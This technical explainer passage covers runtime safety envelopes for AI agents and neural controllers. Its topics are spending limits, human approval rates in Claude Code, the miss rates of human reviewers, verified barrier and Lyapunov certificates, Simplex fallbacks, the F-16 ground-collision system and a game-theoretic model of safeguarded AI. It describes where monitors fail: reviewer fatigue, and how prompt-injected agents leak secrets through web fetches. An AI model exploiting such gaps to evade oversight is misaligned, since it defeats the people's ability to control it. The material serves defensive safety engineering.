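Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. If an email program holds each message for ten minutes, the fallback during that time is to cancel the message. But the delay helps only if a mistake might be discovered in that time, for example because the user reviews the waiting messages or another program checks them. Delays also have drawbacks, such as the price of a share changing while a trade is waiting.

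A spending limit doesn't reverse any payments, but it caps the total loss. If the payment software blocks spending above $1,000 a day, the agent can't spend more than that, whatever it tries. This is an envelope claim, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which payments will be mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi similarly suggest letting agents use a pre-approved budget for actions whose effects someone can offset at a known, limited cost.

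The limit has to apply to the total. If each payment is limited to $100 but the number of payments is not limited, an agent can lose $100,000 in 1,000 payments. Some trades can also lose more than they cost. For example, an agent that sells borrowed shares has to buy them back later, and their price has no upper limit. Leaks of secrets are even harder to limit by total, because one leaked password may do more damage than a thousand leaked documents.

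### Asking a person

Human approval adds another judgement before an action, but if a person approves an irreversible action by mistake, the harm is just as permanent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 percent).

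Combining auto mode with the testers' judgments would have helped very little, because the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that auto mode works, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The testers also had to answer many routine requests, and the share of dangerous commands they rejected fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Users pay more attention to some other decisions, such as whether to accept Claude Code's plan for a whole task, which they reject 39 percent of the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

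These results suggest asking people for approval rarely and about actions that matter, but current methods of choosing those actions still produce many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, nine more than a simple rule requiring approval before every change.

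The extra requests added some protection. In 29 successful attacks, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action. Their rules would have paused the agent before that action in all 29, and the simple rule in only 18. The difference came entirely from web page fetches. A fetch can leak a secret even though it seems only to read information, because the address can contain the secret and the website's owner receives it as soon as the agent makes the request.

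## Barrier and Lyapunov functions that are learned, then verified

When engineers cannot calculate a system's recoverable states directly, they can train a neural network to mark the boundary of a safe region, then prove that the boundary is correct. The network serves as a *certificate*, a function of the system's state whose properties imply that the system is safe or stable. The envelope then includes a learned component that has been verified.

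### The conditions

A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Let f(x) describe how fast each variable of the state x changes. As the system moves, B changes at the rate

Ḃ(x) = ∂B/∂x₁ × f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ × fₙ(x).

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions:

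1. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
3. Ḃ(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

A run that starts with B ≤ 0 could become unsafe only if B rose through 0, and the third condition prevents this by requiring B to decrease wherever B = 0. The proof therefore needs no simulation, and the guarantee holds for all time.

For a car that brakes in front of a wall, let d be its distance from the wall in metres, v its speed in metres per second, and

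B = v²/16 − d.

This is the distance the car needs to stop at 8 metres per second squared, minus the distance it has. If the brakes really achieve 9 metres per second squared, B changes at the rate (v/8) × (−9) + v = −v/8, so it falls for as long as the car is moving. In a crash, d is zero while v is still positive, so B is positive. A car that starts braking with B ≤ 0 therefore never crashes, so all states with B ≤ 0 are recoverable and a Simplex switch could use B for its test.

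A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at an equilibrium x*, a state in which it can rest. V must be zero at x* and positive everywhere else, and its time derivative V̇ must be negative everywhere except at x*. V resembles the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest.

These conditions usually hold only in a limited region, and the guarantee no longer applies once a run leaves it. Engineers therefore look for a level c such that every state with V ≤ c lies inside the region. A run that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V keeps falling, so the run converges to x*. The set is part of the system's *region of attraction*, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to x*.

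### A certificate with two neurons

If a system moves in steps, the condition on the rate becomes a condition on the next state. Take a system with one variable, whose next state is

x′ = 0.9x + w,

where w is a disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05. The specification requires that |x| never exceed 2. The certificate is a network with two neurons:

V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

If x is positive, only the first neuron is active and V = x. If x is negative, only the second is active and V = −x. The network therefore computes |x|, and at the next step

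V(x′) ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.05.

V falls by at least 0.1|x| − 0.05 at each step, which is at least 0.05 whenever |x| ≥ 1. A system that starts with |x| ≤ 2 therefore reaches |x| ≤ 1 within 20 steps. It also never leaves the region |x| ≤ 2, because one step from there gives |x| of at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 = 1.85.

If the disturbance can reach 0.25, the system can move from x = 2 to 1.8 + 0.25 = 2.05, so the certificate no longer holds, even though the network is unchanged. Training another network would not help, because the system itself has become unsafe. If w stays at 0.25, the system drifts from 0 to beyond 2 in 16 steps. An engineer would have to measure w to discover the problem, because inspecting the network alone would show nothing wrong.

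### Random disturbances

If a disturbance has no firm limit, a certificate may be unable to fall at every step, but it can still fall on average. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value a supermartingale. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use such functions for systems that have to reach a target without entering an unsafe region. For some λ > 1 and ε > 0, they require that:

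1. V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere;
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state;
3. V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state;
4. the expected value of V(x′) is at most V(x) − ε in every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ.

The system then reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The average of V over all runs starts at 1 or less and cannot rise. If V reached λ in more than a fraction 1/λ of the runs, those runs alone would push the average above 1. In the remaining runs, V cannot keep falling by ε on average forever, because it is never negative, so these runs reach the target with probability 1.

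Suppose the disturbance in the one-variable system averages 0.05 in size but is occasionally much larger. The system starts with |x| ≤ 2, the target is |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| ≥ 20 are unsafe. The function V = |x|/2 satisfies all four conditions with ε = 0.025 and λ = 10, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 90 percent. The calculation allows for rare, very large disturbances, but it depends on the average being correct.

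Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, based on how long a system needs to become unsafe. Suppose V can rise by at most 0.5 per step and its expected value shrinks by 1 percent per step outside the target. If λ is 100, V needs at least 198 steps to climb from 1 to 100. The bound on the probability of failure then falls from 1/100 to 0.99¹⁹⁸/100, which raises the guaranteed probability of success from 99 percent to about 99.86 percent.

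### Training, counterexamples and retraining

For linear systems, engineers can compute a Lyapunov function directly, because a quadratic polynomial is always enough. No general method exists for nonlinear systems. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, cite attempts to use neural networks for this purpose from as early as 1993, but say that the earlier methods based on simulation and numerical optimisation did not guarantee correct results. Their own method combines training with a formal check:

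1. The program picks random states from the region of interest.
2. It trains a network until the Lyapunov conditions hold at all of these states.
3. A verifier searches the whole region for a state in which a condition fails.
4. If it finds one, the program adds this counterexample and 20 random points near it to the training data, then returns to step 2. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a certificate.

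The extra points keep the network from adapting to one counterexample at a time, because doing so can produce a long series of nearby failures. The verifier is an SMT solver, a type of constraint solver, that searches for a state other than the equilibrium where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0.

Abate and colleagues demonstrate the loop on a system with two variables, where x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y. The region is a circle of radius 100 around the equilibrium at the origin. Their network has two neurons that square their inputs. The loop succeeded in the third round, after two counterexamples.

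A simplified version of this search is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose all the first training points happen to have y below 1, and training produces V = x² + y². Its rate of change is

V̇ = 2x²(y − 1) − 2y²,

which is negative at all of those points. But at x = 10 and y = 2 it equals 200 − 8 = 192, so this point is a counterexample. Suppose retraining then gives V = 0.0001x² + y², for which

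V̇ = 0.0002x²(y − 1) − 2y².

At the counterexample, V̇ is now about −8. To prove the condition for the whole circle, the verifier can check two cases. If y is at most 1, neither term is positive, and both are zero only at the origin. If y is above 1, V̇ is at most 2(y − 1) − 2y², because x² is at most 10,000. This is negative because y² is larger than y − 1.

The proof covers every state in the circle, but a run can still leave the circle. A run that starts at x = 90 and y = 2 moves out to about x = 122 before it turns back. The largest set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the circle is V ≤ 1, an ellipse that extends to 100 in the x direction but only to 1 in the y direction. The certificate guarantees that a run stays in the circle and settles at the origin only if the run starts in this ellipse. When a controller is described as "verified" on a region, the guarantee may therefore cover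 only some of the starting states in that region.

### Why only the final check matters

As with other proof certificates, nobody has to trust the process that found V. Poor samples or a bug in the training program can waste time, but they cannot make an invalid certificate pass a correct verifier. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the cooperation between an imprecise learner and a formal verifier "unintuitive", but reports that it works on many different problems. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate instead of a training procedure, and an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean verifies it.

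The trusted base still includes the verifier, the equations of motion and the definition of the unsafe states. Some proofs also leave out a small ball around the equilibrium, where V̇ approaches zero. Several studies use the SMT solver dReal, which works to within a small numerical tolerance. It never misses a real violation but may report false ones, and near the equilibrium it often cannot distinguish a slightly negative V̇ from zero, so researchers exclude the ball before running it.

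With the ball removed, the proof can show that the system comes close to its equilibrium and stays close, but not that it comes to rest there. The two-neuron certificate has the same limitation, because V is guaranteed to decrease only when |x| is above 0.5. For most vehicles this makes little difference. Abate and colleagues avoid this limitation by using polynomials, which their solver handles exactly. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines a separate proof of stability near the equilibrium with an SMT check further out, but warns that the solver tends to fail near the boundary between the two regions.

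### Results on small systems

Abate and colleagues measured how the time to find and verify a certificate depends on the size of the network and of the region. They allowed at most 100 rounds, with 30 seconds for each verification. The table shows some of their times, in seconds, for the two-variable system.

| Radius of the region | 2 neurons | 50 neurons | 200 neurons | Two layers, 10 and 5 neurons |
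|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 11 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 11 | 119 | 222 |
| 500 | timeout | 12 | 372 | timeout |

A network with two neurons was not flexible enough for the largest region, and two-layer networks were too hard to train and verify on it. The other systems in the study had two or three variables.

*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys work on learned barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and contraction metrics. Contraction metrics show that different runs of a system move closer together over time. Most of the work surveyed concerns barrier and Lyapunov functions.

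A year later, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) presented *Fossil 2.0*, a tool that can train a controller and its certificate together. It also handles combined requirements, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe area and then staying near the goal. They tested it on 17 problems, running each ten times from different random starting weights. The table shows the average times over the successful runs for five of the problems.

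| Property | State variables | Controller | Hidden neurons in the certificate | Average time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 2 | learned | 5 | 0.25 s | 10 of 10 |
| Convergence from a given set of states | 3 | learned | 8 | 42 s | 10 of 10 |
| Safety | 3 | learned | 15 | 12 s | 9 of 10 |
| Safety | 8 | none | 10 | 124 s | 7 of 10 |
| Reach a goal safely and stay near it | 2 | learned | 12 in each of two networks | 28 s | 10 of 10 |

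A failed run means only that the tool reached its limit on the number of rounds, so the system may still be safe. The certificate for the eight-variable problem uses a linear activation function, so its ten neurons together compute only a linear function, which makes the result less impressive than it seems. The learned controllers were also small, each with a single hidden layer of fewer than ten neurons. A drone's position, speed, orientation and rotation alone require 12 state variables, so these problems are simpler than those posed by most real vehicles.

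Random disturbances make certificates harder to obtain. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a simulated agent that moves in two dimensions through nine rooms, with random noise at every step. The agent must get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. When they trained a single network for the whole task, the agent occasionally hit a wall, and the method could not certify the network.

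They then divided the task into trips between rooms and trained a separate policy and certificate for each trip, with a limit of four hours. The trips they could certify had guaranteed success rates of 57.7 to 75.1 percent. The best complete route combined three trips with guarantees of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 percent. The agent has to succeed at all three, so the guarantee for the whole task is their product, about 33 percent.

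The proof guarantees only that the combined policy succeeds at least one time in three. Its real success rate is probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs touched a wall. But a guarantee that low doesn't justify deploying the agent, and every further trip would lower it.

### Certificates for computer chips

Learned certificates have worked on a much larger scale for digital hardware. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to serve as certificates that a chip design meets its specification. These specifications can include liveness properties, which a monitor cannot enforce by watching a single run. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program partly funded the work.

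Their example is a circuit that repeatedly fills a buffer and then empties it. One requirement is that the buffer always becomes full again. The proof uses a *ranking function*, which is similar to a Lyapunov function. Here it counts down from 8 to 1 as the buffer fills, in effect giving the number of steps until the buffer is next full. If the buffer could stop becoming full, the function would have to keep falling forever, which is impossible because it has a lowest value.

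For each design, the method trains a network on random simulated runs, converts its weights to integers, and then uses an SMT solver to check the ranking conditions for every possible step of the circuit. Because the verified network and the circuit both use exact integer arithmetic, rounding cannot invalidate the proof.

The method used networks with hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons and solved 180 of 194 tasks within five hours each. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the best academic tool 117. That commercial tool solved all ten tasks for one design, a VGA display controller, but the method solved none of them because training got stuck before the network satisfied the conditions even on the sampled runs.

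In experiments by Giacobbe and colleagues, checking a certificate took longer than training it in 97 percent of the tasks, although they stress that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. Training is fast because it uses only samples, whereas the solver has to cover everything the circuit could do.

These proofs also use a more accurate model than proofs about vehicles, which have no exact specification for conditions such as a wet road. The design file specifies exactly how the circuit's logic behaves, apart from manufacturing faults and physical effects.

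### Faster verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification remains the main bottleneck for vehicles and robots. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that simple interval bounds are often too loose on large regions, while SMT solvers do not scale well. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) finds that exact methods are hard to apply to systems with many variables and to deeper networks. It recommends bound propagation, the technique behind the best neural network verifiers.

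In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended the verifier α,β-CROWN to also bound the derivatives in the Lyapunov conditions. On the systems they could formally verify, the extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

Li and colleagues also changed the training. Earlier methods often needed a controller that already worked, and their certificates covered only a small part of the region of attraction. Li and colleagues first simulate runs to estimate how far the region extends, then train the network on points both inside and outside the current estimate. Training on the outside points helps the region grow, and including the inside points keeps it from collapsing. The program starts searching for counterexamples only when the controller nearly works. The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume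 of those from earlier methods, depending on the system. The largest ratios are probably due as much to how small the earlier regions were as to how large the new ones are.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. Their program calculates bounds on B over whole sets of states during training, whereas ordinary training evaluates the network at individual points. For example, it encloses all the unsafe states and penalises the network if the lower bound on B there is not positive. It also covers the boundary B = 0 with small sets and bounds Ḃ on each. When the total penalty reaches zero, all three barrier conditions hold everywhere, so no separate check is needed. The trusted base then includes the code that computes the bounds instead of a verifier. Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that the method scales well with the number of variables.

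Some of the recent progress depends on simpler models. One set of queries in the 2026 verification competition concerns a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. Ladner and colleagues explain that the α,β-CROWN team replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The whole query then consists of ReLU neurons, which many tools can handle. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises this approximation. Extending the result to the original equations would require bounding the approximation error and showing that the certificate tolerates it.

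*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still calls it challenging to train a controller and a Lyapunov function together and prove them correct. Its method applies to systems with known equations.

### Certificates that have passed only tests

Some researchers train a certificate but don't formally check it. Such a function satisfies the conditions at the sampled states but may fail between them. Suppose V = |x| is a candidate Lyapunov function for a system whose state x changes continuously, and V̇ is not negative on an interval 0.001 wide somewhere between x = 0 and x = 2. Each random sample from the region |x| ≤ 2 has a 1 in 4,000 chance of landing in that interval, so 1,000 samples miss it with a probability of 78 percent. Every run that starts further out on the same side is unable to cross the interval and never reaches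 x = 0.

In higher dimensions, random samples cover even less. When Li and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, the final region of attraction filled less than 1 percent of the area they sampled, so almost all uniformly random samples would have landed outside it.

Training on samples often produces a correct certificate. Giacobbe and colleagues had to retrain the network in only four tasks, but they needed the solver to identify those tasks.

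Untested gaps between samples matter less when the alternative is no certificate at all. A formal check needs equations for the system, while training on samples needs only a simulator or recorded data. Žikelić and colleagues mention a method that learns a policy and a barrier function without a model of the environment. They note that it does not guarantee any probability of safety, because nobody verifies the function. The method may still make the policy safer in practice, and engineers can measure the improvement by running the system. Those measurements are statistical evidence, with the usual limits of sampling, and should not be called a "certificate" without that qualification.

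### One policy or every policy

How engineers use a verified certificate determines whether it supports a behaviour claim or an envelope claim. Edwards and colleagues distinguish a certificate for a system with one particular controller from a *control certificate*, which proves that in every state some command satisfies the conditions.

The two-neuron example can illustrate both. Suppose the system responds to commands u as follows:

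x′ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05.

If a policy always chooses u = −0.1x, the next state is 0.9x + w, as before. V = |x| then proves the behaviour claim that this policy keeps the system within |x| ≤ 2. If retraining changes the policy to u = 0.05x, the system can move from 2 to 2.15. The old proof does not cover the new policy, even though V has not changed. The certificates from Fossil, Žikelić and colleagues, and Li and colleagues have the same limitation, because each proof includes the trained controller.

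V can be used in a filter between the policy and the actuators. In any state with |x| ≤ 2, the filter accepts a command u if |x + u| ≤ 1.95 and otherwise replaces it with −0.1x. An accepted command leads to a state with magnitude at most 1.95 + 0.05 = 2, and the replacement leads to one with magnitude at most 1.85. The system therefore never leaves the region, whatever the policy does. This is an envelope claim that still holds if the policy is retrained, but retraining V would require a new proof.

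The filter needs actuators that can carry out its replacement commands. At x = 2, cancelling the worst disturbance requires a command of at least 0.05 towards zero. If the actuators can produce only 0.04, the system can reach 2.01 whatever the filter does, and V = |x| is not a control certificate for this region. A filter also has to evaluate V while the system is running, so rounding errors and delays matter more than they would for a function used only in a proof.

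Both uses depend equally on the limit for w. If the disturbance reaches 0.25, the filter can accept a command that takes the system to 1.95 + 0.25 = 2.2. Engineers would first have to find out that the disturbance had grown. They could then lower the filter's limit from 1.95 to 1.75 and use a stronger replacement command, provided the actuators can move the system by at least 0.25 per step.

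## What verified fallbacks cost in performance

If engineers lower a filter's limit from 1.95 to 1.75, the system can withstand a larger disturbance. But when the disturbance is small, the filter also rejects commands that would have done no harm. An envelope is *conservative* when it overrides actions that would have been safe.

A simple formula measures what overriding costs. Suppose the fallback has control for a share f of the time and achieves a fraction r of the network's full performance. The whole system then delivers

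(1 − f) × 1 + f × r = 1 − f(1 − r).

If the fallback has control 15 percent of the time (f = 0.15) and delivers 20 percent of full performance (r = 0.2), the system delivers 88 percent of full performance, a loss of 12 percentage points. Conservatism causes only part of that loss. If the network would have caused an accident during a third of the time that the fallback had control, 4 of the 12 points come from necessary interventions and 8 from unnecessary ones.

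The formula suits a vehicle that delivers parcels all day, because the vehicle's performance adds up over time. It works badly for a mission that can fail as a whole. If a drone turns back one minute before reaching its target, the mission fails even though f is small.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest other ways to compare two envelopes around the same controller. Engineers can count the time steps when the fallback has control, measure how much the envelope changes the commands, check how close to the safety boundary it acts, or compare the volumes of the safe sets.

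### Sources of conservatism

Some conservatism comes from worst-case models. If a car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one, a monitor that can't detect water has to brake 25 metres earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry.

Recoverable sets can also be too small. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with two variables, position x₁ and speed x₂, which must both stay between −1 and 1. The controller can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. They use a Lyapunov function to find a safe set:

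1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂² ≤ 1.

This is an ellipse with an area of about 2.74. The best possible controller could keep the system safe when it starts anywhere in a set of states with an area of about 3.67, so the ellipse covers only about 75 percent of that set.

The gap can grow quickly with the number of variables. A shape that extends 87 percent as far as it could in each direction covers about 76 percent of the area in two dimensions, but only about 19 percent of the volume in the 12 dimensions of a drone's state. The effect on f depends on how often the drone needs to enter the missing states.

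In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) looked for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set of states from which a pendulum's fallback can recover. For a rover, they found it too hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles instead.

A weak fallback lowers r and also raises f, because it has to take over sooner. A fallback that uses only half the car's braking power needs 50 metres to stop even on a dry road. Several fallbacks help. Hobbs and colleagues describe collision-avoidance designs for less agile aircraft that consider three or more escape manoeuvres and start the last available one just before it is too late.

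The largest losses can come from never returning control to the network. In early Simplex designs, the fallback kept control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. If a network makes one bad decision a tenth of the way through a mission and nobody re-enables it, the fallback runs the remaining 90% (f = 0.9). If the fallback performs at 20% of the network's level (r = 0.2), the mission delivers 28% of full performance, even if the network would have made no further mistakes.

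### Returning control and retraining the network

*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes a design that returns control to the network after a fallback and also trains the network to need the fallback less often. Under one proposed rule, the monitor simulates the network for several steps and returns control if no new switch would occur. Under the other, it waits until the system is far enough from the switching boundary. Neither rule weakens the safety guarantee, because the ordinary check still applies to every command after the return.

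One case study is a simulated rover that drives to a target past 12 obstacles at up to 0.8 metres per second. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the network's next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The fallback then stops the rover, picks a random safe direction and drives that way. The network regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

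The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and had control for 70,974 time steps. If the runs were about as long as those in later tests, f, the share of time the fallback had control, was roughly 5 percent. The system therefore delivered at least 95 percent of full performance, even if the fallback made no progress towards the target. The performance loss was concentrated in the affected runs, where the fallback had control for about 16 seconds on average, longer than a typical complete run.

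While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands that have no effect on the rover. A simulator works out what each command would have done, and a training program penalises those that the fallback could not have recovered from. Phan and colleagues tested the network by itself from the same 1,000 starting points at several stages of this retraining:

| Retraining updates | Runs that reached the target | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that ran out of time |
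|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 970 | 8 | 22 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, which drew on situations the rover had met in operation. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the table doesn't show how much the network would improve in new surroundings.

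Their other case study is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The controller can't remove insulin after an overdose, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs, but in none of the remaining 9,600. The average test score rose from 824 before retraining to 2,402 afterwards, mostly because the tests lasted longer. Tests stopped at the first unrecoverable command and averaged 217 steps before retraining, but all ran the full 500 steps afterwards. The score per step rose by only about a quarter.

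Retraining can also make a network more dependent on its fallback. In a pendulum experiment, the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the network on the replacement. Networks trained this way issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average, while networks penalized during training for their own bad commands never issued one.

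The formula leaves out some ways the surrounding software can reduce performance. Nesti and colleagues ran the network under Linux and the safety functions in a separate partition of the same chip. Messages between the partitions take time, and each device, such as a camera, has to belong to one of them. Graphics processors make a network faster on average but its delays less predictable, so the monitor may have to use the fallback only because a good command arrived late. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each works well by itself. In their experiments on a real pendulum and a rover, the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component.

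### Changing a command as little as possible

A filter can adjust the network's command instead of replacing it. At each step, the kind of filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² over all commands u that the actuators can carry out, subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0.

Here u_net is the network's command. The constraint comes from a barrier function and keeps the system in its safe set. This filter takes more computation than a simple switch, but its output changes smoothly. A switch can make the command jump near the boundary, which wears out actuators and disturbs passengers.

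For a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, let h = d − v²/16 be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed. The filter prevents h from shrinking faster than the rate kh, where the designer chooses k. This limits the car's acceleration to

8(kh/v − 1).

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The table compares the resulting accelerations under a Simplex switch that checks every 0.1 seconds and under two filters.

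| Distance to the wall (m) | Simplex switch | Filter with k = 2 | Filter with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 35 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| 30 | +2 | −4 | −6 |
| 27 | −8 | −6.4 | −7.2 |

Both filters brake less sharply than the switch, but they start earlier. With k = 1, the filter overrides the network when the car still has 20 metres to spare. A larger k delays the override and makes it more abrupt. The filter makes the smallest change that its constraint allows at each moment, but this doesn't minimise interference over the whole trip.

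*The black-box simplex architecture for runtime assurance of multi-agent CPS* applies a similar idea to groups of robots and aircraft. It extends Black-Box Simplex by blending the network's commands with the fallback's, so performance drops less when intervention is necessary.

In barrier-based Simplex, the monitor still switches between two controllers, but a program derives the switching rule from a barrier certificate. The program uses a Taylor expansion to estimate how much the certificate's value could change before the next check, so the rule takes little computation. In tests on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network, with a neural controller, the researchers reported that the rule was "not overly conservative" and that the system stayed safe even when an attacker manipulated the network.

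Another Simplex design for self-driving cars aims to avoid relying on a worst-case model. When the car's behaviour departs too far from the model's predictions, the system quickly learns a new model from recent data. The car could then avoid driving as if every road were wet, but its safety depends on the system learning an accurate model in time.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force accepted gaps in protection to keep unnecessary interventions rare. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16s in autumn 2014, has three groups of requirements. Hobbs and colleagues list them in order of precedence:

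1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, ranking collision prevention last was critical to the collision-avoidance system's acceptance. Under the first group, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Under the second, it must not act during landings, and the pilot can turn it off. The aircraft has no automatic protection in these situations, so the system doesn't support an envelope claim that covers every possible pilot.

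The designers also had to define an unnecessary intervention. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and triggered the recovery when they felt they should. The researchers measured how many more seconds each pilot could have waited before the recovery would have scraped the ground. They decided that an automatic recovery is unnecessary if it starts with more than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would have pulled up by the time 1.5 seconds remained.

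In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness and the aircraft fell at more than 900 feet per second. At that rate, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. That one rescue shows only that such a late intervention can work in a steep dive.

An overly conservative system could have made the aircraft less safe, because pilots might have switched it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. For low flying, pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers, which gives less protection but avoids nuisance recoveries.

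Designers could tolerate more interventions with a neural network in control than with a person, because a network would not get annoyed and disable its monitor. The interventions would still reduce performance for the operator, who could decide to remove the envelope.

### ARIA's economic model

Companies or countries that accept a loss of performance may fall behind competitors that don't. In his 2024 plan for ARIA, Dalrymple models this as a game in which two players each choose either mainstream AI or safeguarded AI, which operates only with quantitative safety guarantees.

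For the first T years, safeguarded AI earns a share α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn. The players use that time to end the period of acute risk, for example by building defences against rogue AI. After that, they can safely use AI's full potential. Because later income counts for less, the model discounts it by 5.33 percent a year, the US central bank's interest rate at the time. With γ = 1/1.0533, safeguarded AI has an overall value of

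α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

as a fraction of the value of mainstream AI that causes no accident.

Both conservatism and the range of fields where safeguarded AI works affect α₀. If safeguarded AI achieves 88 percent of full performance, but only in fields that account for a fifth of AI's potential value, α₀ is about 0.18.

Dalrymple assumes that mainstream AI has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident that destroys all value, compared with 0.6 percent for safeguarded AI. A player with safeguarded AI has a 5 percent chance of winning a race against a mainstream rival. The loser keeps 10 percent of the winner's value if mainstream AI wins without an accident, and at least 99 percent if safeguarded AI wins.

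His main example has T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9 percent, which makes α about 66 percent. A player's expected payoffs are then:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses safeguarded AI | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Neither player gains by switching alone if both choose safeguarded AI (0.66 versus 0.51) or if both choose mainstream AI (0.28 versus 0.08), so both outcomes are stable. With these payoffs, a player should choose safeguarded AI only if the rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same. With five rivals who are each 90 percent likely to cooperate, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. In 2026 Ammann judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, which makes the 57 percent threshold harder to meet.

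Dalrymple concludes that cooperation can be stable if the period of restraint lasts less than 15 years and safeguarded AI yields more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value. His formulas give slightly stricter limits. At 5 percent, cooperation is stable for up to about 14 years, and a 15-year period requires 8.6 percent.

The assumed risk of an accident matters much more. The table shows the smallest α₀ that makes cooperation stable at different levels of that risk, with the other assumptions unchanged.

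| Accident risk of mainstream AI | T = 5 years | T = 10 years | T = 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 78% | 83% |
| 20% | 16% | 53% | 65% |
| 30% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

If the risk is 50 percent and the period is ten years, cooperation would be stable even if safeguarded AI earned nothing during that time. If the risk is 10 percent, safeguarded AI would have to earn 78 percent of what unconstrained AI earns. Dalrymple chose 50 percent as the "minimally confident" value rather than estimating it from evidence, so someone who believes the risk is low would find little reason in the model to cooperate.

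Whether cooperation is stable also depends on the discount rate. In the main example, cooperation requires an accident risk of at least 34 percent. At a discount rate of 1 percent, which Dalrymple also considers, a 9 percent risk would be enough. At a 10 percent rate, even a 50 percent risk would not make cooperation stable. A government planning for future generations and an investor who wants a quick return could therefore agree on the risk and still make opposite choices.

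### Closed markets and general assistants

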